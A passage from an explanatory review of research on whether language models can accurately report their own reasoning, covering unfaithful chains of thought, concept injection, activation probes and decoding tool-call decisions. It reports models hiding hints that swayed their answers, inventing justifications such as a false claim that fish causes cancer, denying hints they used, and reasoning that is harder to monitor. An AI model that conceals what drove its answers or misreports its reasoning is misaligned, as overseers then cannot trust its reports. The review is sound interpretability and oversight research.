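After Plunkett and colleagues trained the models to state the correct weights for half of the agents, the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The models also got better at reporting weights that nobody had trained into them, such as those they use when choosing a cereal for Jean Valjean. For these weights, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This result is the most useful if it holds up, because the preferences worth uncovering in a deployed model are ones that nobody installed on purpose. However, guessing is harder to rule out here, because these weights aren't random and an outsider with common sense might get many of them right.

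Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test for introspection. Fine-tuning may have taught the models a description of each agent's tastes alongside the tastes themselves. The models' reports would then come from that description rather than from the weights in use, and could become inaccurate if the weights later changed. *Strangers to Themselves* reports a similar problem. Fine-tuning models on records of their own behaviour improved their predictions of that behaviour but also changed how they behaved, so the predictions partly described their past behaviour. Concept injection, in which researchers steer a model with the vector of a known concept and ask what it notices, is a more direct test of introspection.

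### Explanations that help predict the next case

An explanation can also be useful without being a complete account of the model's reasons. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked whether a model's explanation of one decision helps an observer to predict its decision in a similar case. For example, a model judges whether a patient has heart disease and explains its judgement. Another model then predicts what the first will say about a patient who differs in one or two respects, once with the explanation and once without it. If *A* is the share of correct predictions, the score is

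(*A*with − *A*without) / (1 − *A*without),

which is the fraction of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers.

Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the score ranged from 11% to 37%. Explanations from other models that had given the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as a sign of privileged self-knowledge. Similarity could again be part of the reason, since two models can agree about one patient while weighing the symptoms differently. Either way, the explanations were informative, which seems to conflict with *Strangers to Themselves*, but the tasks are quite different. Mayne and colleagues asked about one concrete decision and similar cases, where a model can point to the patient's age or chest pain, while *Strangers to Themselves* asked for rates of behaviour across many situations.

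About 5% to 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued straight and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved. A reader who saw only the first answer would have had no reason to doubt that the principle decided it.

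### The chain of thought as a report

Many models now write a long chain of thought before they answer, and it can mislead readers about how the model decided. Turpin and colleagues (2023) showed this early on in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), they added text to the prompt that suggested a particular answer, and the models' answers shifted considerably towards it, but their reasoning did not mention the suggestion.

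Chen and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the test on models trained specifically to reason, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option A, or metadata containing the answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. For hints that included a claim of unauthorised access to the answer, Claude mentioned the hint 41% of the time and R1 19%. The chains that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that disclosed it, so the models were not leaving it out for brevity.

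Training on harder problems, where a model needs its chain of thought more, raised disclosure at first, but the rate then levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. The models learned to do this in over 99% of cases, but in most test settings they disclosed it less than 2% of the time. Often they invented a justification, such as a long argument that fish increases the risk of cancer.

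Most of these hints are unmentioned, in the sense used earlier, because nobody asked about them. Models also misreport hints, and *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* cites work in which reasoning models denied seeing any hint even though they had demonstrably used one.

More recent figures are higher, but they depend on how disclosure is measured. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 reasoning models and found disclosure in 69.7% of the 10,276 cases where a hint had influenced the answer. The rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. For these figures, a Claude Sonnet model judged whether each chain of thought disclosed the hint. A second judging procedure gave an average of 82.6% and ranked some models in the opposite order. The larger of two OLMo models disclosed more than the smaller one according to the first judge (81.0% against 56.9%) but less according to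 the second (71.9% against 80.2%). DeepSeek R1 scored 74.8% in this study, compared with 39% in the test by Chen and colleagues. The rates from different studies are therefore poor evidence of a trend. Newer models are also not necessarily easier to monitor, and OpenAI stated in September 2026 that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without naming the hint, so disclosure of a hint may not be a good measure of faithfulness. For instance, a hint might lead a model to reconsider an option and find a real argument for it, which would then be part of the reason for its answer. This defence doesn't apply to the invented arguments about fish, because the hinted answer earned the reward whether or not it was true.

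Chen and colleagues also caution that their questions were easy enough for the models to answer without a chain of thought, and that a model that needs to work through a problem in writing may be less able to hide what it relies on. Conversely, when researchers can decode a model's choice from its activations before the reasoning starts, the chain of thought may contribute little to that choice.

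### Right about the facts, wrong in the act

All these tests ask a model about itself. A model can also answer correctly about its situation and then act as if the facts were different. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) measures how often this happens, mainly in fast models that choose an agent's next action by scoring a list of options in a single pass. These models write no reasoning to inspect.

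Li and colleagues collected 19,663 situations from household simulators, text games, customer service and other settings. In each situation, they asked 18 models to choose an action and to answer factual questions with known answers, such as whether the last action had succeeded or what the agent was carrying. The models answered each question separately, so no answer could influence another. For the six most accurate models, between 73% and 85% of the wrong actions came in situations where the model answered every factual question correctly.

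Part of this is an artefact. Depending on the system and the simulator, between 5% and 42% of the "wrong" choices in the simulators turned out to be as good as the official answer. The questions may also have missed the fact that mattered. To rule this out, Li and colleagues give a condition that doesn't depend on any model. Let *S* be a group of situations that share the same correct answers to all the questions, and let *G*(*s*) be the set of correct actions in situation *s*. The questions are sufficient for the group only if

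⋂ *G*(*s*) ≠ ∅, taken over all *s* in *S*,

meaning that at least one action is correct in every situation of the group. If there is no such action, even someone who knew all the answers could not tell what to do.

They then built 1,200 situations that meet the condition. Each has a short list of rules to apply in order and a history that determines which rules apply. A commercial model called JEV answered questions about the relevant facts almost perfectly, and it always chose the right action when it received the facts without the history. It chose correctly only 79.1% of the time when it had to work from the history itself. This rose to 96.8% when Li and colleagues added JEV's earlier answers to the prompt. JEV could therefore report the facts on request but did not reliably use them when choosing an action. The reasoning model in the study, GPT-6.1 Sol, chose correctly from the history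 92.8% of the time, and most of its remaining errors did involve a misread fact.

Stated plans did not always match actions either. In one household simulator, Li and colleagues asked models for the next sub-goal, such as fetching an object or taking it to an appliance. In 37% of the cases where JEV chose a wrong action, it had answered every factual question correctly and also named the right sub-goal. GPT-6.1 Sol, by contrast, chose a correct action 95.3% of the time but named the sub-goal the researchers counted as correct only 35.2% of the time, so the sub-goal as they had defined it was not guiding its choices.

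In the customer-service tests, Li and colleagues edited a single field in a record so that company policy now required a different action. Four of the stronger models answered every question about the edited records correctly, yet they switched to a different action in only 22% to 57% of the cases tested. These results are the most troubling for anyone who relies on interviews, because asking those models about the records would not have revealed the problem. The study compares only answers and actions, so it doesn't show whether the models failed to represent the edited fact while choosing, or represented it and gave it too little weight.

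## Checking a model's answers against its activations

Li, Krishnan and Padman could only compare models' answers with the models' actions. Researchers with access to the activations can also check a model's account of how it reached a decision. Behaviour alone can't show whether that account is accurate, because a model may predict its own action correctly and still misdescribe the computation behind it.

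### Two ways to add 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the internal steps Claude 3.5 Haiku used to add 36 and 59 and get 95. Two computations ran in parallel. One estimated the total at about 92, and the other used only the final digits, working like a memorised table in which 6 and 9 give 5. The model then combined the two results to get 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. Any estimate between 90 and 100 would have led to the same answer.

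When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools.

| Computation traced in the model | Method the model described |
|---|---|
| Estimate the total from rough sizes: about 92 | Add the ones: 6 + 9 = 15 |
| At the same time, look up the final digit for a 6 and a 9: 5 | Carry the 1 |
| Combine the two: 95 | Add the tens and the carried 1: 3 + 5 + 1 = 9, which gives 95 |

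Both methods give the right total for every sum if carried out correctly, so checking the model's answers can't show which one it uses. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations people had written, but learned to add separately, by whatever method worked in training. If so, its explanation resembles the shoppers' praise for the stockings' fabric.

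There are two reasons for caution. The model may have taken the question as asking how to add 36 and 59, in which case its answer was correct. The tracing also uses a simplified stand-in that only approximates the network, so the traced account may be incomplete.

### Planting a state and asking about it

A model that gives one false explanation may still give other reports that depend on its internal states. To test whether a report does, a researcher needs to know what the state is, and the surest way is to insert it into the model. Jack Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* does this with a technique called concept injection.

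To make a vector for "bread", Lindsey gave the model the request "Tell me about bread" and recorded the activation just before its reply. He then subtracted the average activation for 100 other words. If *h*(*w*) is the activation for the word *w*, the vector is

*v*(bread) = *h*(bread) − (1/100) Σ *h*(*w*), summed over the 100 other words.

The subtraction removes what all such requests share and leaves mostly what is specific to bread. Lindsey made vectors for 50 randomly chosen words this way.

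Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so in half the trials, then asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. In the injection trials, Lindsey added one of the vectors to the residual stream at a single layer, from just before the question until the end of the reply.

A reply counted as a success if it was coherent, claimed to detect a thought, and named the right concept only after making that claim. The order matters because steering a model with "bread" tends to make it talk about bread, and it can then infer from its own text that something is wrong. Even the reply "I am thinking about love" could occur if steering affected only the model's choice of the last word. A model that first answers "yes" must already have registered something unusual.

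Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers among the models tested, succeeded in only about 20% of trials at the best injection layer and strength, so a "no" was little evidence that nothing had been injected. A "yes" was more informative, because none of the regular production models claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection.

The 20% success rate also depends on favourable settings. The best layer was about two thirds of the way through the model. Injections in later layers sometimes made the model mention the concept without recognising an injected thought. Among the strengths tested (1, 2, 4 and 8), 2 and 4 worked about equally well, and injections that were too strong made the replies incoherent. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", without explaining the experiment, injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but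 only 2 of 50 replies suggested that the model had recognised the injection. Even in the successful trials, Lindsey could check only whether the model had detected an injection and named the right concept. The model also described one injection as "overly intense", a detail it may have invented.

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to asking a model about its plans. He asked the model which word came to mind when it read a certain sentence, but wrote the model's reply himself, using an unrelated word such as "bread". When he then asked whether the model had meant to say that, it usually called the word an accident. If he had injected the "bread" vector while the model was reading the sentence, it more often claimed it had meant to say "bread", and sometimes made up a reason. Injecting the vector after the word had appeared had no similar effect.

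The model's answer about its intention therefore depended on its earlier activations, not only on the conversation it could reread. A grounded self-report requires this causal link. The experiment also shows that a grounded report can be wrong about what happened, since the model had never chosen the word. The most effective layer was earlier than in the detection experiment, so the two abilities probably rely on different mechanisms.

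### Could the model just be saying yes?

Injection might disturb a model enough to make it say "yes" more often. Lindsey tested this by injecting the same vectors while asking 20 unrelated questions whose correct answer is "no", such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The model did not say "yes" more often. The evidence from open models is more mixed. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Godet found that steering Mistral-22B pushed it towards "yes" about as much for "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" as for the question about injected thoughts. But Godet also found that the model could detect injections better than chance in a task without yes-or-no answers.

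*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Macar, Yang and colleagues (Lindsey is a co-author), studies how Gemma3-27B, an open model, detects injected thoughts. "Gate" features push the model towards answering "no" and are most active when there is no injection. In slightly earlier layers, a very large number of "evidence carrier" features respond to disturbances in different directions and suppress the gates. When the researchers reset the gates to their values from a run without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gates' values from an injected run into an undisturbed one made the model report a thought up to 25.1% of the time. Resetting the features that push most strongly towards "yes" made no meaningful difference.

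If a single "yes" direction explained detection, injecting the difference between two concepts, A minus B, and injecting its reverse, B minus A, could not both trigger a report. Among pairs of concepts that the model usually detected, both did in 23.3% of cases. A general bias towards "yes" may contribute to detection, but it can't fully explain it.

The mechanism seems to come from the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Before that training, Gemma claimed to detect a thought in 42.3% of trials without an injection, about as often as in trials with one. The same training also seems to suppress correct reports. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in the activations that makes the model refuse requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%.

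### Detected inside, denied in the answer

In both of these studies, the injection was still active while the model answered. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed an opening exchange, then stopped steering and asked about that exchange. Because they had fixed the wording of the exchange, the injection could not reveal itself through odd wording, and the model could detect it only through stored results of its earlier processing.

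When simply asked, the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. Adding a document that explained how a transformer can draw on its earlier states and summarised Lindsey's results raised these probabilities to 39.9% and 0.8%. The logit lens showed the signal emerging around layer 48 of 64. The probability of "yes" after an injection approached 100% near layer 60, then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. A researcher who only sampled the model's answers to the plain question would have recorded a denial. In the terms used earlier, the model misreported the injection, although the injection was reportable.

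The wording that will draw out a correct answer is hard to predict. Asking vaguely whether some concept seemed "salient", after meaningless filler text, gave 84% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The accurate description of the procedure gave only 70%, even with the helpful document. In Llama-3.3-70B, the same document lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues acknowledge that the vague question may be easier because the model can answer it from the concept's effect, without detecting that anyone intervened.

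Wording may also explain why Singh and colleagues failed to replicate the effect in Qwen2.5-72B. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found only 55% accuracy in that model with no added document, but between 79% and 94% with each document they tried, including one about gardening.

Others doubt that the model has access to the particular state at all. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), Lederman and Mahowald argue that a model can detect that something is unusual without knowing what, and then often invents the concept it names. The results from Gemma partly support them, since detecting an injection and naming the concept rely largely on different layers. In Qwen, the evidence is mixed. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked it to choose the injected concept from a list of nine, it was almost always right about programming and never right about cats or bread. They accept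 that a correct choice may show only that the injected concept still affects the model, without showing that the model recognises it as injected. (A finer version of the experiment separates the part of the vector that the Jacobian lens can express in words from the rest.)

According to Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, Singh and colleagues also report that models which detect injections can't reliably distinguish them from matching changes to the prompt. This suggests that the models are detecting anomalies in general, which would be of limited use for finding unreported plans. An injected "bread" vector stands out because it doesn't fit the conversation. A plan that the model formed in response to the conversation would presumably fit, so the model might not detect it.

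Song and colleagues, by contrast, found no sign that models have inside knowledge of the probabilities they give to sentences, which arise without any intervention. This is compatible with the injection results, because a model might notice a large disturbance from outside without having special access to the ordinary quantities that shape its output. A model may also answer a question about good English from general knowledge of grammar, much as the model asked about 36 + 59 described the method taught in school.

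### When the report is better than the probe

A probe can be less accurate than a model's report, although the researchers in these tests trusted the activations and doubted the report. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found this in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*. They had the open model gpt-oss-20b move through a 9×9 text maze, where it had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. The model saw the whole maze at every step and reasoned before it moved.

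For 15 situations, researchers asked the model whether the neighbouring square in each of the four directions was blocked. It answered correctly every time. They also tried to decode the same facts from the activations recorded when the model originally chose its move.

| Direction | Model's report | Probe before reasoning | Probe after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 100% | 73.3% | 73.3% |
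| Right | 100% | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Up | 100% | 100% | 93.3% |
| Down | 100% | 80.0% | 93.3% |

A researcher who relied on the probes would have wrongly concluded that the model could not tell where some of the walls were. Relying on the model's answers could lead to the opposite mistake, because the model gave them in a separate run with the maze in view and may have worked them out then. A correct answer shows that the model can obtain a fact from its input, but not that it represented that fact when it chose its move, let alone used it.

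In three collisions, the model chose to move into a wall, but when asked about the same maze, it correctly reported that the direction was blocked. These cases rule out the explanation that the model couldn't read the maze. They don't show how common such failures are, because they were picked for being failures, and Okcu and colleagues call them illustrative.

The way researchers collect answers can also make a model look less informed than it is. In 33 situations, researchers asked the model whether the key was in a neighbouring square. Its most likely answer was right 67.4% of the time, while the most common of ten sampled answers was right 97.0% of the time.

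To measure how well the model's moves match its decoded beliefs, Okcu and colleagues combined the probes with an estimate of what the model was trying to achieve. Let *q*(*s*) be the probability that the probes give to situation *s*, and let *T*(*s*, *a*) be the situation that follows when the model takes action *a* in *s*. Let *g* be the value the model appears to place on a situation, inferred from its moves. If the model takes action *b*, the belief-action gap is

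*R* = maxₐ Σ *q*(*s*) *g*(*T*(*s*, *a*)) − Σ *q*(*s*) *g*(*T*(*s*, *b*)), with both sums over *s*.

The gap is zero if no other action has a higher expected value, given the decoded beliefs. It averaged 0.467 when the researchers made the model act without reasoning and 0.268 when it reasoned first. After reasoning, however, the probes' accuracy at identifying the model's exact square in the maze fell from 34.8% to 13.1%. Reasoning therefore seems to have brought the model's moves closer to its apparent goals without giving it a more precise representation of its position. The weak point is *g*, which predicted only 45.2% of moves in new situations even after reasoning, so some of the measured gap may reflect a poor estimate of the model's goals.

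Okcu and colleagues also interrupted the model as it reasoned and asked it which move it preferred, along with six factual questions about the maze. Its preferred move changed 682 times between interruptions, but the correctness of at least one answer changed in only 14 of those cases. In 66 of the 161 changes from a good move to a bad one, all six answers stayed correct. The model's answers would have given little warning of a mistake, although features based on them, including how uncertain they were, slightly improved predictions of when it would abandon a good move.

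### Training models to explain themselves

If models explain themselves badly because they were never trained to do it well, training might help. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) used established interpretability methods to produce the correct answers, then fine-tuned models to give those answers in words. They trained a copy of the model under study as the explainer and left the original unchanged. They also trained other models to explain the same original, to test whether a copy has an advantage.

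The first task was to describe what a feature responds to, such as the names of cities. Li and colleagues took features of Llama-3.1-8B from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many simpler components. They inserted a feature's vector into the explainer's input as though it were a word and asked for a description. They then tested the explainers on features left out of training and on whole activations, which were never used in training.

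| Explainer of Llama-3.1-8B | Match with reference descriptions, new features | Score on whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Trained copy of the same model | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Trained Llama-3-8B, a close relative | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Trained Llama-3.1-70B, with its activations aligned first | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Trained Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Description of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |
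| Untrained copy, best of five attempts | 40.1 | 43.3 |

Another language model judged how well the descriptions matched the reference descriptions. The second score measures how well a description predicts where the activation pattern appears in new text. Training carried over well to new features, and the explainer could not have done this by repeating the description of the most similar feature it had seen. On whole activations, the trained copy scored only a little higher than an untrained one, but the untrained copy had the advantage of five attempts.

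Li and colleagues conclude that models are better explained by trained copies of themselves than by other models. But Llama-3-8B, a different model, did as well as the copy, and Li and colleagues also found that having similar activations helps. The copy's advantage over Qwen therefore does not show that the copy is inspecting itself, which is the same problem Song and colleagues raised about self-prediction. The copy is still useful in practice. With only 0.8% of the training features, it reached 71% to 89% of its eventual scores, compared with 24% to 66% for Qwen.

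In the second task, the explainer had to predict whether patching, which replaces part of an activation, would change the model's answer to a factual prompt, and what the new answer would be. A trained copy of Qwen3-8B got the full prediction right 64.0% of the time, compared with 54.1% for a trained Llama and 5.0% for an untrained Qwen.

The third task involves the kind of hints that reasoning models often don't mention. Li and colleagues added a line such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions and asked whether removing it would change the model's answer. Removing the hint would have changed the answer in about half of the cases. Untrained Qwen predicted a change only 8.6% of the time. After training, it gave fully correct predictions in 83.4% of cases, compared with 58.1% for Llama with the same training. Training can therefore at least partly correct the failure to recognise the influence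 of hints. But Li and colleagues trained a separate explainer for each task, so these results don't show that a model taught to describe features would also become more honest about hints.

Training also improves the detection of injected thoughts. Macar and colleagues trained a single vector on 400 concepts and added it permanently to Gemma's activations. On 100 new concepts, the model detected injections 74.7 percentage points more often, and both detected and named the concept 54.7 points more often, still without false alarms. They think the vector mostly makes the model more willing to report what it already detects. According to the same study, Rivera and Africa (2026) reached up to 95.5% detection by fine-tuning, but their models became worse at refusing harmful requests. Both studies tested new concepts with the same question they had used in training. Macar and colleagues say it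 is uncertain whether improving reports of injections would also improve reports of other states, such as deception.

The detection results are harder to explain as learned guesses than the hint results. The prompt is the same with and without an injection, so a model can't detect an injection from the text. In the hint task, the explainer's input includes the question and the hint. It could learn that hints tend to sway answers to hard questions, or it could work out what it would answer with and without the hint, much as Binder and colleagues suspect their models do. Llama's 58.1% is a rough indication of how well a different model can do from the text alone. The copy's additional 25 points may come from its similarity to the original.

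Changing the internal state that carries the hint's influence, while keeping the prompt the same, would help to show whether an explainer has access to that state or is making a learned guess. The explainer in the hint task would fail this test because it is a separate copy that receives only text, so changes to the original model's activations could not reach it. The feature explainers, by contrast, receive a vector from the original model, and activation oracles extend this approach to open-ended questions about another model's activations.

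## Decoding a choice before it is stated

A model may choose an action before it writes anything about it. If so, researchers should be able to predict the action from the model's activations at that point, without asking the model. They usually test this with a linear probe. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained such probes on a common choice for language-model agents, whether to call a tool (such as a search engine or a calculator) or reply without one.

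### Building a linear probe

A probe meant to forecast a model's actions needs training labels taken from those actions. Esakkiraja and colleagues ran two small open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on requests from two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL, and labelled each run 1 if the model went on to call a tool and 0 if it didn't. When2Call also lists the correct action for each request, but a probe trained on those labels would learn what the model ought to do. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), for example, trains a probe to predict whether a task needs a tool, while *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) trains one to predict whether the model calls a tool.

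The researcher then chooses a token position and a layer to record activations from. To detect a choice before any reasoning, the position has to come just before the first reasoning token. Esakkiraja and colleagues also recorded activations at several points during the reasoning and at its end. They sampled about every fourth layer and trained a separate probe for each combination of layer and position.

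Let *x* be the recorded activation. The probe has one weight for each number in *x*, and it computes

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*w* · *x*)),

where *w* · *x* is the sum of the numbers multiplied by their weights. The result, *p*, is the probe's estimate of the probability that the model will call a tool. If *y* is the label, training adjusts the weights to make the average of

−*y* log *p* − (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)

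as small as possible. This penalty is largest when the probe is confident and wrong. The method is ordinary logistic regression, and its simplicity is the point. A probe that can only add up weighted numbers has little ability to work out the answer for itself, so if it succeeds, the activations probably already contain the answer in a simple form.

An activation contains thousands of numbers, so a probe can fit a few hundred training examples by chance. Its score is therefore meaningful only on examples it did not see in training. Esakkiraja and colleagues divided their data into five parts and tested on each part in turn, after training on the other four. Giving the probe fewer numbers also makes a chance fit less likely. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) had 784 items with 2,048 numbers each, and reduced the 2,048 numbers to 16 combinations before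 fitting anything.

A random split can still make the test too easy if near-copies of a test example end up in the training data. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* by keeping all the states from each question on the same side of the split. Trying many layers and reporting the one with the best test score can also inflate a probe's score, because the best result is partly luck. It is safer to choose the layer using only the training data.

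The usual measure of success is AUROC. Suppose there are *N*⁺ runs with a tool call and *N*⁻ without one, and let *z* be the probe's score for a run. Then

AUROC = (1 / *N*⁺*N*⁻) Σᵢ Σⱼ [1 if *z*ᵢ > *z*ⱼ, ½ if *z*ᵢ = *z*ⱼ, otherwise 0],

where *i* runs over the tool calls and *j* over the other runs. If two tool calls score 0.9 and 0.4, and two other runs score 0.6 and 0.1, the tool call has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Accuracy can be misleading when one outcome is rare. In a task where an agent should speak up only 13% of the time, a classifier that always predicts silence is right 87% of the time, but its AUROC is 0.5.

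### Tool calls before the first reasoning token

Just before the reasoning began, Esakkiraja and colleagues' best probes had an AUROC above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three of the four cases. The AUROC dropped about 5% of the way into the reasoning and returned to nearly 1 by the end. The probe's prediction before the reasoning agreed with its prediction at the end more than 80% of the time. In the remaining cases, the model's choice may have changed during the reasoning, or the early prediction may have been wrong.

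To test whether the model uses what the probe reads, the researchers turned to steering. They averaged the activations before reasoning over the runs with a tool call (*μ*₊) and over the runs without one (*μ*₋), and took the difference:

*v* = *μ*₊ − *μ*₋, *h*′ = *h* + *αv*.

Here *h* is the original activation, *h*′ is the steered one and *α* sets the strength. A positive *α* pushes the model towards calling a tool and a negative one pushes it away. For each direction, they used 100 new examples in which the unsteered model had done the opposite. At the highest strength, the choice flipped at these rates:

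| Model and benchmark | Tool call abandoned | Tool call added |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

(A second tally in the paper gives 45% for the first figure.) A vector of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped no choices, so the flips were not simply the result of disturbing the model.

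The experiment is weaker evidence about when the model makes its choice. The researchers computed the vector from activations recorded before the reasoning, but they kept adding it while the model reasoned and wrote its answer. The flips therefore show that this direction in the activations influences the choice, but they don't show that the model had already chosen when it began to reason. When Qwen3-4B answered without reasoning, adding the vector at the same strength flipped only 18% to 29% of choices, which is consistent with much of the effect building up during the reasoning.

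The steered models often wrote justifications for their new choices. In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Qwen3-4B normally explained that it couldn't play music. After steering, it reasoned that it should set the volume to 100. In another example, steering the model away from a tool call led it to question whether "Pleasanton" was a complete location, until it abandoned a hair salon search that it would otherwise have run.

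Two other language models sorted the changes into categories. They agreed on a category in 58 of the When2Call cases where steering made Qwen3-4B call a tool. In 53 of these, the main change was that the model invented facts, default values or user wishes to support the call. Its reasoning adapted to the steering without mentioning it, much like the unfaithful chains of thought described earlier. Because the researchers steered the model in all these cases, the result doesn't show that unsteered reasoning also just justifies a choice already made.

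*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) reports that another choice, whether to comply with a request or refuse it, can be decoded early, and concludes that the reasoning of current models is largely after-the-fact justification. It also cautions that early decoding doesn't in itself indicate a fault, because the right decision is obvious for some prompts. For example, a model can decide immediately to call a weather tool when someone asks about the weather, without hiding anything.

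### Could the prompt alone give the answer?

Esakkiraja and colleagues do not report a text baseline, which is a serious omission given their data. Some requests in When2Call come with no tools, so a classifier could get those right by noticing the empty list. The BFCL test combines a set of requests that the available tools can handle with a set that they can't, and the two sets may differ in wording. An AUROC of 0.95 might therefore be well above what a classifier given only the prompt could achieve, or barely above it. The steering results show that the model uses something along this direction, but they don't show how much the probe adds to reading the prompt.

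The missing baseline is easy to build. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes the standard version, which counts how often each word occurs in a prompt, gives rare words more weight, and trains a logistic regression on the counts, just as the probe does on the activations. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* treats a probe as evidence of internal information only if it beats both this classifier and a rule that always guesses the most common label.

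In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) predicted which of several tools a request needs from a model's activations. They averaged the activations over two or three requests for each tool and matched new requests to the closest average. A separate text-reading model that saw only the request did about as well. On a benchmark where the candidate tools were similar, the text-reading model was right 75% of the time, while the activation method scored between 43% and 77% across three models.

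In the same study, however, steering by adding the difference between two tools' averages switched the call to the target tool in 56% to 78% of the pairs tested, depending on the model. Random vectors of the same length switched at most 3 of 210. Information inside a model can therefore influence its action even when an observer who reads that information can predict the action no better than one who reads the prompt.

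Wu and colleagues also checked whether steering merely made the model more likely to write the target tool's name. In the last layer, a vector built to do only that worked at least as well as their steering vector, so success there is weak evidence of how the model chooses. In the middle layers, their vector switched more calls than the other one in the three models they examined closely. Their vector never separated near-synonyms such as "send_email" and "send_message".

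Probes can also find little sign of an early decision beyond what the text already reveals. In *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026), Qwen3-8B followed a group conversation and decided whether to speak up or stay silent. For the first three quarters of its reasoning, probes predicted the decision with an AUROC of only 0.64 to 0.68, compared with 0.631 for a text baseline. The probes' AUROC was 0.976 at the end, but by then the reasoning may have stated the decision. Qwen3-8B is a larger relative of Qwen3-4B, so early decisions seem to depend at least partly on the task.

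Activations gave a clearer advantage in *Claim Laundering* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents whose actions fail without warning. The study tested JEV, the fast decision model from the study by Li, Krishnan and Padman, and several similar open models. In one example, an agent has to turn on Wi-Fi. Its log records a successful tap on the switch, but the screen shows that Wi-Fi is still off. One of the open models gave a probability of 0.65 to declaring the task complete, while a probe on its activations put the probability that the step had worked at 0.00.

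The probes in this study predict whether the last step worked, which should decide the next action, rather than predicting the next action directly. On phone screens from apps left out of training, probes on three open models had an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.80, compared with 0.59 for a classifier that counted words on the screen and 0.63 to 0.69 for the models' own scores for "complete". In the study's other two settings, a household simulator and a web shop, the probes and the text classifier both scored 1.00, because failed actions left obvious traces such as the message "Nothing happens."

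Even the phone result depends on how good the text baseline was. The classifier used only the text on the screen, not the goal, so it couldn't check whether the screen showed what the user had asked for. A language model given both might do much better. The gap of about 0.2 shows that the activations contain more information than a list of the words on the screen, but it doesn't show that reading the activations is the only way to detect the failure.

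A baseline can be too weak in other ways. Wang and colleagues predicted when an agent needed to condense its history, with an AUROC of 0.831. Word counts scored only 0.616, but from about a quarter of the text that the model had seen. The length of the history and the number of turns alone scored 0.751, so the fairest estimate of what the activations add is the smaller gap. (Another language model supplied the labels, so the probe predicts that model's judgement of when condensing would help, not what the agent did.)

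### Decoding a route

Unlike a single tool call, a plan links several choices. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for plans in GPT-OSS-20B, the model that Okcu and colleagues tested, as it moved up, down, left or right through similar text mazes. They recorded the model's activations before and after it reasoned about its first move, and tried to use them to predict up to ten of its subsequent moves.

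The researchers used a small transformer as the decoder because a linear probe gives only one prediction and they wanted a sequence of moves. This brings back the risk that the decoder solves the maze itself, so they made it predict all the moves at once, which prevented it from using its first moves to guess the later ones. They also compared decoders with one, two and four layers. If the decoder were solving the maze, the largest should have consistently performed best, but the two-layer version did best overall.

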